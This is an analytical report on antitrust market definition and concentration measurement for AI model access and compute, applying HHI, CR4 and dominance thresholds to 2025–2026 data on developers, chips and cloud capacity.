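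The Competition Bureau may define separate markets for different groups of buyers if a seller can charge them different prices. A developer that sells tokens at one list price can't charge programmers more than translators, which is a reason to keep those uses in one market. A coding tool with its own subscription is a better candidate for a separate market. So is a consumer chatbot, because a company that has built software around a programming interface can't replace it with a chat subscription. The International Center for Law & Economics also distinguishes assistants, which mainly respond to prompts, from agents, which carry out tasks. Assistants and agents belong in separate markets only if customers would not switch between them when prices change.

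Many people use several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 170 active and mostly tech-savvy users, found that they used an average of 2.83 platforms each and that only 17.6% used just one. Businesses spread their use less. In Microsoft Azure data up to mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their use to one model. Someone who uses two products already has another to turn to, but the two may not be substitutes, since that person may prefer one for code and the other for writing.

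OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, a study by the corporate-card company Ramp, found that only 5.8% of US businesses that spend money on AI used platforms like OpenRouter in June 2026. A sensible first market for business customers is paid access to general-purpose models, including hosted open-weight ones. The evidence also justifies a second calculation for frontier models alone, because customers with the hardest work have fewer alternatives.

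### Chips, rented capacity and training

An analyst should put chips and rented computing capacity in separate markets, at two levels of the same supply chain. A developer that needs compute can buy chips or rent them from a cloud company, but a sole seller of chips would supply the cloud companies as well. If chips made up half the cost of rented capacity, a 5% rise in their price would add about 2.5% to the rent, and developers who switched to renting would still be using the monopolist's chips. The OECD also lists chips and rented capacity separately.

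Training a model and running it afterwards (inference) need overlapping but different kinds of computing capacity. A large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips, which the developer can later use for inference. Specialists such as Groq and Cerebras compete on how fast they run models, mostly open-weight ones. These companies limit what a cloud company can charge for inference, but they offer little to a developer planning a frontier training run. Training capacity could be a separate market if cloud companies can price large linked clusters separately.

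Whether in-house chips belong in the same market as Nvidia's depends on who could switch to them within a year. Anthropic trains partly on Amazon's chips, so at least one frontier developer has an alternative. But the OECD lists high switching costs, long development times, slow-growing supply and existing software as obstacles. Chips that Google keeps for itself are harder to classify because nobody else can buy them, yet they let Google buy fewer from Nvidia and so give it some bargaining power.

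Published figures for Nvidia show how much the market definition can matter. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the 2023 market for GPUs, the type of chip it makes, at 90%. Hindustan Times counts all AI computing power and puts Nvidia's share at about three-fifths. The dates and units differ, but part of the gap probably comes from in-house chips such as Google's TPUs, which a count of GPUs leaves out.

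Training rarely has a price. A developer trains a model for its own use and then decides whether to build it into its own services, sell access to others or do both, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) describes. Most customers cannot respond to a rise in the price of access by training a model themselves. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a frontier training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run costs $300 million, a customer would have to spend $6 billion a year on access before a 5% price rise added that much to its annual bill.

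The research and development market described in the US antitrust agencies' 2017 guidelines on licensing intellectual property is a better fit. It consists of the assets used in research towards a new or improved product and the close substitutes for that research. The agencies would define such a market only if the ability to do the research depended on specialized assets or on the characteristics of particular firms. Frontier training probably qualifies, because few firms have the necessary chips and staff. The market would then include every firm able to train a frontier model within a stated period, whether or not it sells anything. Instead of asking whether a single owner of all these firms' training programmes would raise prices, the authority could ask whether that owner would slow the programmes down or withhold the results.

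### Where the market ends geographically

To set a market's geographic boundaries, an authority asks whether customers would turn to suppliers elsewhere if a sole seller in one area raised its price by 5%. Sending a model's output across a border costs almost nothing, so the market for model access would be worldwide if only delivery costs mattered. But the Competition Bureau also considers legal barriers, tariffs and government purchasing rules, which can narrow the market.

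Quartz (2026) reported in July that US companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models in every week since February 8, 2026, with a peak of 46%. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A market limited to US suppliers would leave out suppliers that these buyers use every week. However, Ramp finds that American businesses as a whole still use Chinese models very little.

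"Chinese model" is also an awkward category. If the weights are open, an American company can run the model on chips in the United States without breaking a rule against sending data to China. Some buyers face tighter limits. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices in 2025, so officials there could not respond to a price rise by switching to its app. Such government buyers would form a separate market if sellers could charge them a different price.

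The chip market has firmer boundaries because US export controls limit what Nvidia may sell in China. If Huawei raised its prices, a Chinese buyer could not switch to the Nvidia chips that the controls forbid. Worldwide market shares would therefore overstate that buyer's options. The OECD warns that countries dependent on imported AI are exposed to export controls and to selective access to the best models. A price test does not capture either risk, because a supplier that refuses to sell has no price to compare.

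### How authorities have drawn AI markets

On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival general-purpose AI assistants until its antitrust investigation ends. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes these assistants as a growing market. According to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*, the Commission distinguishes them from specialized bots that businesses use for tasks such as customer support.

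The Commission's preliminary view was that Meta is probably dominant in consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area and may be using that position against rival AI assistants, according to European Interest's *Commission sets out its preliminary view that Meta breached EU antitrust rules*. The Commission did not need Meta to have a large share of the market for AI assistants, so an analyst who looked only at shares of AI use would have missed the case. Verdict reports that the investigation leaves out Italy only because the Italian authority had already acted there. The area an investigation covers need not match the geographic market.

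The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered consumer chatbots and foundation models separately in 2024, when it cleared Microsoft's hiring of most of the AI company Inflection's staff. Other authorities may avoid choosing a single market definition. Canada's Competition Tribunal accepts that a precise definition is often neither possible nor necessary, and a firm may be dominant under every plausible one. *AI and Downstream Market Competition* (2025), a paper by the consumer policy group CUTS, quotes advice to the European Commission to put "less emphasis" on market definition for platforms and more on how their conduct causes harm. That is reasonable for deciding a complaint, but anyone applying a 35% threshold has to define the market first in order to calculate a share.

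### New products and moving boundaries

A new product can affect an antitrust case even when it falls outside the defined market. In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta found that Google illegally monopolized general search. By the time he ruled on remedies in September 2025, people were asking chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, and he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He did not add chatbots to the search market, because they had not replaced search engines. But he treated them as a possible threat to Google, refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and extended his ban on exclusive distribution contracts to its Gemini assistant.

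Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and bar Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the finding and argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

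In FTC v. Meta, a new product moved the market boundary. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020, alleging a monopoly in personal social networking, which it defined as Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the small network MeWe. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the market also included TikTok and YouTube. Users spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends, and they switched between these apps and TikTok or YouTube when one became unavailable. Adding TikTok alone was enough to defeat the case, because the FTC had to prove a current monopoly. The agency appealed in January 2026.

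Evidence from outages and bans needs some care. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, an experiment with TikTok users, people valued other social apps more when everyone lost TikTok than when they alone gave it up. The alternatives become more useful if friends move together. An AI assistant's usefulness depends less on who else uses it, so the difference should be smaller for AI assistants.

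The Meta case took almost five years to reach a ruling, while a frontier model version can lose half its share of revenue in twelve weeks. An authority that defines a market by today's named models will probably have to redefine it before the trial. A definition based on what customers need a model to do would last longer.

### Markets drawn too wide or too narrow

A market that is too wide includes products customers would not accept as replacements, which makes every firm in the original group look smaller. A market that is too narrow leaves out real alternatives and makes those firms look larger. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, 13% of model access. If open-weight models are not close enough substitutes, removing DeepSeek alone raises OpenAI's share from 34% to 39%:

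$$\frac{34}{100-13} \approx 39\%$$

Now suppose instead that the study's market is too narrow and omits rival sales worth a quarter of its total. OpenAI's share falls to 27%:

$$\frac{34}{100+25} \approx 27\%$$

At 39%, OpenAI would fall within South Africa's presumption of dominance. At 27%, it would be below every threshold discussed so far.

For frontier capability, drawing the market too widely is a more serious mistake than drawing it too narrowly. If only one developer's model can do a certain kind of advanced research, and sales for that work are 5% of all model access, the developer's share of the wide market could be 5%. Every safe harbour would cover that share, even though customers for that work would have no alternative. A market drawn too narrowly is easier to notice, because if it contains a single model version, the developer always has 100% and a threshold cannot distinguish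 one developer from another. Calculating the share under each plausible boundary guards against both mistakes, and a firm that exceeds the threshold under all of them deserves attention even if the right boundary is disputed.

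## Measuring shares of access to models

On November 27, 2026, OpenAI ranked fifth by tokens among the companies that run models for OpenRouter's customers, with 4.9% of the total. It ranked first by money for the same day's traffic, according to estimates in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026). A share of model access therefore depends on the unit as well as the market's boundaries, and changing the unit can move a developer across a 35% threshold.

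### Revenue and business spending

Competition authorities usually start with revenue, which gives more weight to products that customers pay more for. Developers announce revenue figures or disclose them to investors, and groups such as Epoch AI collect them. These figures leave out free use, developers' internal use and use of downloaded weights. They also combine chat subscriptions with sales to software companies, though the two may belong in separate markets. For a company like Google, an analyst must first separate model sales from the rest of the business.

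Revenue shares go out of date quickly. Using Epoch AI's data, Zhang and colleagues estimate that total revenue grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. At those rates, if OpenAI began with 60% of the two companies' combined revenue and Anthropic with 40%, their shares would be equal a year later.

Payment records are more current. Ramp, the corporate-card company, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. But a count of paying businesses gives a firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm that spends millions, and Ramp sees only its own customers. Government purchases are harder to observe because governments often do not disclose the details of their contracts with developers (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Buy versus Build an LLM*).

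Sales through another company's cloud can appear in both companies' accounts and be counted twice. Suppose developer A sells $300 million of access directly and $100 million through a cloud company, while developer B sells $400 million directly. Each has half the market, and the HHI is 5,000. If an analyst adds the cloud company as a third seller with $100 million but leaves the same sales in A's total, A and B fall to 44% each and the HHI falls to 4,074. The analyst should count each sale once and credit it to the developer whose model the customer used.

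Vantage's estimates credit the company that runs a model rather than the one that trained it, which can change which company appears to lead. For August 26, 2026, Vantage estimated receipts from OpenRouter's customers of $3.26 million for OpenAI, $1.73 million for Claude Platform on AWS and $1.51 million for Amazon Bedrock, with a separate entry for Anthropic's direct sales. Both Amazon services sell Claude, which Anthropic trained. If most of Bedrock's receipts came from Claude, Anthropic's total across all three entries would be close to OpenAI's or above it.

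### Tokens, requests and users

Token counts measure how much text models read and write, whether or not anyone pays. Google said in May 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) puts the world total at roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion, which would give Google between 46% and 64%. This share is well above 35%, but Google's count covers all its products, including many that people use without choosing a model or paying for one. OpenRouter handled about 100 trillion tokens a month at the time, or 2% of the world total.

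A token count weights cheap and expensive tokens equally. In the week of April 13, 2026, open-weight models processed 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for 15% of spending, so closed models' tokens cost about five times as much on average. In another OpenRouter ranking, from the second half of 2026, a free Nvidia model ranked ninth by tokens with no revenue.

Token counts also depend on how software uses a model. An AI agent working through a long task resends much of the same text at every step. The model's host can store and reuse that text (caching), but it still counts toward the total each time. Borri and colleagues found that cached text had grown to roughly 40% to 50% of OpenRouter's tokens. A popular coding tool could therefore raise its model supplier's share of tokens just by sending longer histories.

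Counting requests avoids that problem but gives a one-line question the same weight as a 100-page document. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) compared developers by text requests in November 2026, but an earlier version of the chart used tokens. In the April week, the HHI across developers was 1,565 by requests and 1,117 by tokens. Anyone who joined the two charts into one series could mistake the change of unit for a sharp rise in concentration.

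A ranking of models can also hide the leading developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was first in OpenRouter's ranking from the second half of 2026, with 17.4 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek had three models in the top ten that together processed 23.8 trillion. The April HHI was 333 across individual models, less than a third of the figure for developers. An analyst should add up the shares of all of a developer's models before comparing the total with a threshold, because the developer controls them.

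User counts include people who pay nothing, so they measure the reach of consumer chatbots better than revenue does. Developers announce their own totals, and other companies estimate website visits. *Language model provider shares in 2026* (2026), a compilation from secondary sources, puts OpenAI at about 53% of visits. These counts miss people who use a model through another company's software, and they count the same person several times. Respondents in *Beyond Benchmarks* used an average of 2.83 platforms each, so a chatbot that every respondent used would have only 35% of the total if each platform's users were added together.

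### Downloads and self-hosted models

Downloads are the main evidence of access to open-weight models that people run themselves. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues obtained the complete download records of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. They found that automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, so for many results they counted only downloads of models less than a year old.

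Even these cleaned figures depend on who gets credit for a download. Among models from the last year of the data, an account called lmstudio-community led with 16.4% of downloads, DeepSeek followed with 9.6%, and CR4 was 36%. But lmstudio-community mostly repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to credit either the repackager or the original developer. To judge who can build a frontier model, the original developer should get the credit.

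Hugging Face's download totals also include image generators and small text classifiers, and one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Still, downloads and token counts give roughly similar estimates of the relative use of two leading open-weight developers' models. DeepSeek had 2.1 times as many downloads as Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, in the last year of Longpre and colleagues' data. *State of AI* reports that DeepSeek had 2.6 times as many tokens as Qwen on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025.

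*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured publicly reachable servers that run Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. The servers were spread across 4,465 networks, and the ten largest networks had 42% of the observations. The HHI was only 243, but it measures concentration among the networks where the models run, so it is not evidence that many developers trained them. The data also exclude servers behind a firewall.

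### Two measurements from 2026

The March 2026 study *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* covers the whole market for running language models. It estimates that between early 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, CR4 fell from about 95% to 81%, and the HHI fell from 4,558 to 2,086. The author, Mingdeng Du, gathered list prices for 318 models, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models and 62 past prices, none of which show how much each company sold. Du acknowledges using proxies for market share because there were no data on transaction volumes, but does not explain what the proxies were.

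The numbers themselves give a clue to what is missing. OpenAI's 34% contributes 1,156 points to the HHI, so the other 66% of the market must contribute 930. The number of equal-sized firms that would do so is

$$\frac{66^2}{930} \approx 4.7$$

and each would have about 14% of the market. That leaves little room for small sellers, although Du writes of dozens of providers. The proxies probably cover only the best-known developers, which would make all of their shares too high.

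Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", but that label relies on a superseded US cut-off. All five of Du's HHI estimates since 2023 are above 1,800, the current US cut-off for a highly concentrated market. Du also argues that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is less urgent. The downward trend in HHI gives that view some support, but the market is still highly concentrated by the current standard.

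Akimitsu measured shares of actual traffic on OpenRouter. On July 20, 2026, the largest developer had 19%, no other reached 16%, and the HHI was 1,149. Akimitsu published the data and code, so others can repeat the calculation. This HHI is a minimum, because it leaves out the squared shares of small developers that the data group together. Borri and colleagues used OpenRouter's own licensed records and found an HHI of 1,117 for tokens in April, so Akimitsu's figure is probably about right for the platform.

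It is more doubtful that OpenRouter resembles the rest of the market. Its customers are unusually ready to switch, and Zhang and colleagues note that its traffic doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts or the developers' own apps. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because they considered its users and selection of models too limited. Its revenue has also grown between tenfold and thirtyfold a year, far faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Because OpenRouter handles only 2% of the world's tokens, a developer with 19% of its traffic could in principle have anywhere from 0.4% to 98% of the world total.

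The two studies disagree about market shares as well as the HHI. Akimitsu reports that all US developers together had about 33% of OpenRouter's activity in July, while Du gives OpenAI alone 34% of the market. Four months of competition are unlikely to explain the gap. Akimitsu's measurement is sound but covers only a small and unusual part of the market, whereas Du's figure is a rough estimate of the whole market.

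They agree that concentration is lower than the public debate suggests, but this depends on the unit. Borri and colleagues calculated the HHI across developers for the first week of 2024 and the week of April 13, 2026:

| Unit on OpenRouter | January 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 |
| Requests | 1,765 | 1,565 |
| Dollars | 1,996 | 3,436 |

Concentration fell when measured in tokens and requests but rose by 72% in dollars. Borri and colleagues conclude that the market is consolidating, but this depends heavily on their starting point of January 2024, when OpenRouter was tiny. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 83% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in February 2025. That model alone would put the HHI at 6,889 or more, so concentration in dollars roughly halved over the next fourteen months. The model's share of tokens peaked at 47% in February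 2025, and Du's HHI for the whole market in that quarter was 2,290.

The dollar figure for April 2026 is still the most important one in the table. Its HHI of 3,436 is almost twice the US cut-off and equivalent to 2.9 equal-sized developers, whereas the token figure for the same week is equivalent to nine.

### Applying the 35% and 60% thresholds

Some of these sources do not publish the largest share or CR4, but the HHI sets limits on both. Take the April dollar figure. If no developer had more than 35%, the most uneven possible split would be 35%, 35% and 30%:

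$$35^2 + 35^2 + 30^2 = 3{,}350$$

The actual HHI was 3,436, so at least one developer must have had more than 35%. By the same reasoning, the largest share was at least 37%. It cannot have been above 59%, because the square of a larger share would exceed the whole index.

Akimitsu's figures limit CR4 in a similar way. With a leader at 19% and no other developer reaching 16%, the four largest must have had less than

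$$19 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 67\%$$

The leader accounts for 361 of the HHI's 1,149 points, which leaves 788 for the other developers. The next three must together hold at least 29% to produce that total, so CR4 was at least 48%. The exact CR4 depends on shares that appear only in a chart.

For one week in 2025, OpenRouter listed xAI with 28.6% of tokens, Google with 19.6%, Anthropic with 13.2% and OpenAI with 9.5%, which gives a CR4 of 70.9%. The HHI, calculated from the eight largest entries, is about 1,570.

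| Measurement | Unit | Largest share | CR4 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, early 2026 | Proxies for market share | 34% | 81% | 2,086 |
| Akimitsu, July 2026 | OpenRouter activity | 19% | 48% to 67% | At least 1,149 |
| Borri and colleagues, April 2026 | OpenRouter tokens | 11% to 33% | Not published | 1,117 |
| Borri and colleagues, April 2026 | OpenRouter dollars | 37% to 59% | Not published | 3,436 |
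| OpenRouter, one week in 2025 | OpenRouter tokens | 28.6% | 70.9% | About 1,570 |

Du's figures put OpenAI just under the 35% threshold for a single firm, but its true share would reach that threshold if the estimate were only 3% too low. The four largest developers together hold 81%, which is 21 points above the 60% threshold Canada once used for a group, so that result would hold even with a large error. An official applying Canada's 2001 screens to the same market might therefore have left OpenAI alone but asked whether the four leaders held power together.

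The leader's share in Akimitsu is far below 35%, and the combined share of the top four (CR4) could be above or below 60%. On OpenRouter, the leading developer had more than 35% of revenue in April, although no developer could have reached 35% of tokens. Most of that developer's revenue must have come from closed models, because all open-weight models together earned only 15% of the total.

### Concentration by use

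An overall share averages across many kinds of work, so it can understate concentration within each one. Suppose there are four uses of equal size and four developers, each with 70% of a different use and 10% of each of the others. Every developer has 25% of the total, and the overall HHI is 2,500. Within each use, the HHI is 5,200 and most customers rely on one developer.

OpenRouter's traffic is spread unevenly across uses, so a developer's share can depend on whether all traffic or a single use is measured. Zhang and colleagues found that programming accounts for 50.7% of the tokens that OpenRouter sorts by use, technology for 21.7%, science for 10.3% and role-play for 9.7%. A developer that served only programmers and had 19% of all tokens would have about 37% of programming tokens, enough to pass the 35% threshold.

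A developer's share of total tokens may not reveal a monopoly in a small use. Translation accounts for only 0.9% of tokens, so a developer could handle all of it and still have less than 1% of the total.

A lead in capability also raises a model's share more in some uses than in others. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar rival would have about 20 times the rival's share of programming use, but less than twice its share of trivia use. Programming use is therefore more likely to concentrate around whoever has the best model.

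Data on individual uses are less reliable than the overall figures. Since May 2025, OpenRouter's data on each use have listed only the 50 largest models individually, and a few big customers can dominate a small category. A high share within one use is weak evidence of market power if other models could do the same work and customers could easily switch. It is stronger evidence when the work is difficult and only one or two models can do it.

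Many individual customers are more dependent on one supplier than market shares suggest. In April 2026, only 36% of applications on OpenRouter used more than one model. The applications that used only one could still switch more easily than most buyers.

### Choosing the unit

The best unit depends on which kind of control the analyst is assessing. Analysts should choose the unit before seeing the shares so that they don't pick whichever figure supports their conclusion. OpenAI's share in 2026 could be 5%, 34% or 53%, depending on the unit.

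Revenue from paid access, at the prices customers actually paid, is the right measure for judging whether a developer can raise prices or worsen its terms. It is also the right unit for the 35% and 60% thresholds, which authorities designed mainly for shares of sales. Tokens or requests within each kind of work are a better measure of who would lose a service if a developer withdrew its models. These counts should include the developer's own apps and free use, since someone with a free account may depend on a model as much as a paying customer does. For open-weight models, downloads and hosted use should be combined and credited to the original developer. A high share of open-weight use is evidence that the developer has influence, but not that it can withhold the model.

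Measuring share in both revenue and tokens is a useful check. If both measures put a developer on the same side of a threshold, the result does not depend on prices. If the results differ, the analyst should find out why before relying on either. On OpenRouter in April 2026, they probably differed because many customers did not regard cheaper models as good substitutes for closed ones, and paid several times as much per token for the closed models. For frontier models, this makes the dollar share better evidence of market power than the token share.

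## Measuring shares of compute

A developer cannot sell more access to its models than its chips can supply. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, and its customers ran into usage limits, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Shares of compute therefore usefully supplement shares of model access, because they indicate which developers have room to train or serve more.

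Which company leads depends on what the analyst counts. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, Google owns the most, and OpenAI probably used the most compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia's share is far above a 35% threshold, while Google's share of about 25% is below it. OpenAI used about 11% of the compute running worldwide, or 28% of what five leading US laboratories used.

### Who makes the chips and their inputs

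Factories print the most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A later step, advanced packaging, joins the printed chip to high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside it. Akimitsu measured concentration at each step, using 2025 market figures as they stood in July 2026:

| Step | Leading suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |
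| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | One firm, about 86% | At least 7,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

The accelerator HHI is just the square of the leading share, since Akimitsu gives no index for that step.

The HHI is a minimum wherever a source groups small firms together, as in Akimitsu's OpenRouter calculation. This makes little difference for packaging, where TSMC's 90% share alone gives 8,100 and a single rival with the other 10% would raise the total only to 8,200.

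The published figures also narrow down the shares that Akimitsu does not list. In memory, the leader's 57% accounts for 3,249 HHI points, which leaves 925 for the other two firms among SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Those two hold a combined 43%, so their shares must be almost equal, at 21% or 22% each, to produce a number that low. In cloud infrastructure, the three largest firms hold a combined 63% and the market's HHI is 1,410, so none of them can have more than about 29%. No cloud company therefore reaches 35%, although the three largest together exceed 60%.

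Each figure in the study has one of four confidence grades:

- *Measured* figures come from a primary count or an official statistic.
- *Derived* figures come from a calculation on measured ones.
- *Modeled* figures come from a documented estimate with stated assumptions.
- *Proxy* figures stand in for something else, with a known gap between the two.

The cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity. It also covers cloud services in general, most of which long predate the AI boom. Several of the chip figures are estimates by analysts and trade trackers, and Akimitsu warns that they are not audited counts.

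Rough data are good enough for packaging, because TSMC's share would have to be overstated by 40 points for the true figure to be as low as Canada's 50% screen. Cloud shares need more precise data. A fourth company with 2% would bring the four-firm concentration ratio (CR4) to 65%, the limit of Canada's 2011 merger safe harbour, so a small error could change the result.

Nvidia's share is lower when the total includes in-house chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is about 65% of a world total of about 20 million, compared with Akimitsu's 86%. Either share is above the single-firm thresholds in Canada, South Africa, Singapore and the EU. A US court hearing a monopolization case would probably consider 86% high enough, but not 65%.

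The thresholds give a correct warning for EUV machines and packaging. Akimitsu draws each of these markets around a step that a chipmaker cannot skip or replace, so a high share means that buyers have few alternatives. A developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to another designer's will probably still depend on TSMC to package them and on ASML's machines to print them. Two suppliers that look independent in a count of accelerators can therefore stop production for the same reason.

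ASML, which makes lithography machines, is a Dutch company, so the European Commission could act against it for abusing a dominant position. Akimitsu's conclusion that antitrust authorities cannot reach these steps because foreign or state entities control them is therefore too strong for lithography. But Akimitsu is right that no authority can create a second maker of EUV machines by order.

### Who owns the installed chips

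Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. When a developer rents capacity, Epoch AI credits the chips to the cloud company. The five hyperscalers' 71% at the end of 2025 was up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists the amounts for each company:

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
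|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1.0 | 5% |

The four largest owners give

$$\text{CR4} \approx \frac{5.0 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 2.25}{20} \approx 66\%$$

The five companies contribute about 1,240 points to the HHI. If no other owner has more than 5%, the rest of the market can add at most 145, which keeps the index below 1,400. Of the three measures, only CR4 exceeds its threshold, and it is just above 65%. Google's share is well below 35%, and the HHI is well below the US cut-off of 1,800.

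CR4 is so close to 65% that a bookkeeping error would have put it below that threshold. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. With the inflated total of 21 million, CR4 would have been 63%. The same mistake probably explains why Epoch AI at one point put the five companies' combined share at about two-thirds.

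The combined share is more reliable than any one company's. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 11% to about 13% because Meta's spending had grown too fast for the lower figure. If Epoch AI has attributed some of Amazon's chips to Google, the error distorts those two companies' shares without changing CR4.

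Google leads because of the chips it designs itself, called TPUs, which account for about 3.7 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. If an analyst counted only Nvidia's chips, Microsoft would lead with roughly 21% and Google would have about 9%. The count also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI judges that these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

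Ownership figures leave out some control over compute. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its customers, so it supplies more compute than it owns. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but they can also rent chips abroad. That figure also excluded smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its data at the end of April 2026.

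As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's published series ended with the fourth quarter of 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not final. This delay matters more than it would in a slower market because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, the published shares would leave out two-thirds of the compute in existence at the end of the year. If the five hyperscalers also bought 60% of the new compute, their combined share would fall from 71% to about 64%.

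Some evidence suggests that the hyperscalers' share of compute has fallen. Nvidia reported that in the quarter ending January 2026, the five hyperscalers provided only slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue, and its other customers led its growth. Earlier in 2025, four of the five, excluding Meta, had provided about half. But Nvidia's revenue excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips, so the hyperscalers' share of all compute may not have fallen.

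### How much the leading laboratories use

Few developers disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from indirect evidence. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming OpenAI uses the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million.

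The estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. A rival's estimate is weak evidence, and the other evidence does not match it well. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 74% as much capacity as OpenAI by power and 68% as much by H100-equivalents, but its cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may pay less for its chips or may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

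For Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Epoch AI has to estimate what part of the parent company's compute it uses. Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69% were probably installed and running. Google has disclosed that its cloud business takes about half of its AI compute. Epoch AI guesses that work on DeepMind's models takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total:

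$$4.98 \times 0.69 \times 0.46 \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

The two guessed percentages are so uncertain that the 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

To turn such estimates into shares, an analyst must choose a total to divide by. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, gives rough figures for a worked example. It uses these assumptions, all for the end of 2025:

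- Google DeepMind used 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than half of what Google had running.
- OpenAI used 1.7 million.
- Anthropic used 1 million. Epoch AI thought the true figure was probably higher.
- Meta Superintelligence Labs used 1 million, about half of what Meta had running.
- xAI, now SpaceXAI, used 0.65 million, the middle of a range from 0.6 to 0.7 million.
- Chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers do not count towards either developer.
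- Chip companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents, but chips take three months to install, so 16 million were running.

The four largest users then have 35% of the compute running worldwide:

$$\frac{1.9 + 1.7 + 1.0 + 1.0}{16} = 35\%$$

If the total includes only what the five laboratories use, the same four have about 90%:

$$\frac{5.6}{5.6 + 0.65} \approx 90\%$$

The 35% is far below the 60% and 65% thresholds for a group. The 90% is far above both, but this means little because in any list of five firms, the four largest must have at least 80% between them, even if all five are the same size.

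The world total depends on how long installation takes. With no delay, all 20 million H100-equivalents were running, and with a delay of six months, only about 12 million were. The simplest way to allow for this is to change the denominator and leave the laboratories' figures alone. But the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are themselves fractions of what their parent companies had running, so they should rise and fall with the total:

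| Compute running worldwide | Top four, changing only the total | Top four, also adjusting Google DeepMind and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 47% | 41% |
| 16 million | 35% | 35% |
| 20 million | 28% | 32% |

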